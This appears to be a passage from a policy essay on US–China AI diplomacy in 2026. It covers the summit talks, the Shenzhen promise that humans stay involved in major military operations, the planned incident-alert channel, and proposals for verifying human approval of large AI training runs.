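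Neither state had much to gain by breaking the promise. A state whose forces can survive an attack has time to decide, so letting a machine choose would bring little advantage and a terrible risk. As in a harmony game, keeping a person in charge is best whatever the rival does, so the statement probably recorded what both sides already wanted.

The statement still had some value. A government that had wondered whether its rival wanted a machine in charge now had a public answer, and each could hold the other to it. But the statement is little evidence that the two states could agree on something that would slow them down. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president who decided on the basis of an AI system's false warning would still have kept human control in the statement's sense.

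### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chow reports that the two governments had announced few details by July.

The first session took place in New York in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. It was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

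Trump took a different position in public. On the morning of the Washington summit a few days later, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control.

The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly and colleagues noted at the time. But according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced on 26 September a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two governments had also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Wang (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, counts both among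 eight points of consensus that China's foreign ministry published. Wang says the channel is still only a concept, because the two sides had not settled who decides when an incident is serious enough to report.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent set out the plan for November in a speech on the 10th. The dialogue would advance in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet, and the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

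Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), from China's state news agency, reports that Xi called for more communication about AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement about military operations.

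Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of test methods or a working alert channel. So it isn't clear that the planned round took place, and the only reported result is the promise that Bessent described. The two presidents also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and doesn't mention AI.

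Bessent added that the military promise had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, the promise resembles the 2024 statement in that it slows neither side down, since any loss of speed would affect competition. It improves on that statement by covering more than nuclear weapons. But the word "major" excludes most of what drones do, and a human can be "involved" in launching an operation without approving any targets.

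An incident from the spring shows how little the wording of the Shenzhen promise might require. Wang recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and that the chatbot wrongly indicated the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report on the ship, saw it was baseless and had the mission called off. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If the story is accurate, human oversight prevented a dangerous clash. But people had been involved from the start, so the operation would have satisfied the promise even if nobody had reread the report.

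### Proposals for the next step

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, written for War on the Rocks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan (2026) points out that the dialogue and the channel include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She suggests judging them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. By that standard, a working alert channel would be a success even if neither country learned anything from it about who approves experiments in the other's laboratories.

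Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), by an American and a Chinese author, discusses steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Rules about use would address the conduct that worries people most, but they are also the hardest to check, because inspectors would have to see what a system does in action.

Amodei proposed a sequence to the UN Security Council in September. By Roytburg's account, he wanted countries to begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts. This is easier because an alert channel needs no inspectors, but it postpones the verification A needs to know whether B has kept its approvers.

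The two governments could test the approval rule more directly at one large computing centre each. Each would require signed human approval for the biggest training runs at its centre and let the other side check a sample of the signatures. Neither would reveal its best methods if it chose the site carefully. A would learn little about the rest of B's laboratories, but both governments would find out whether inspectors can check human approval at all, which nobody has yet tried between rivals.
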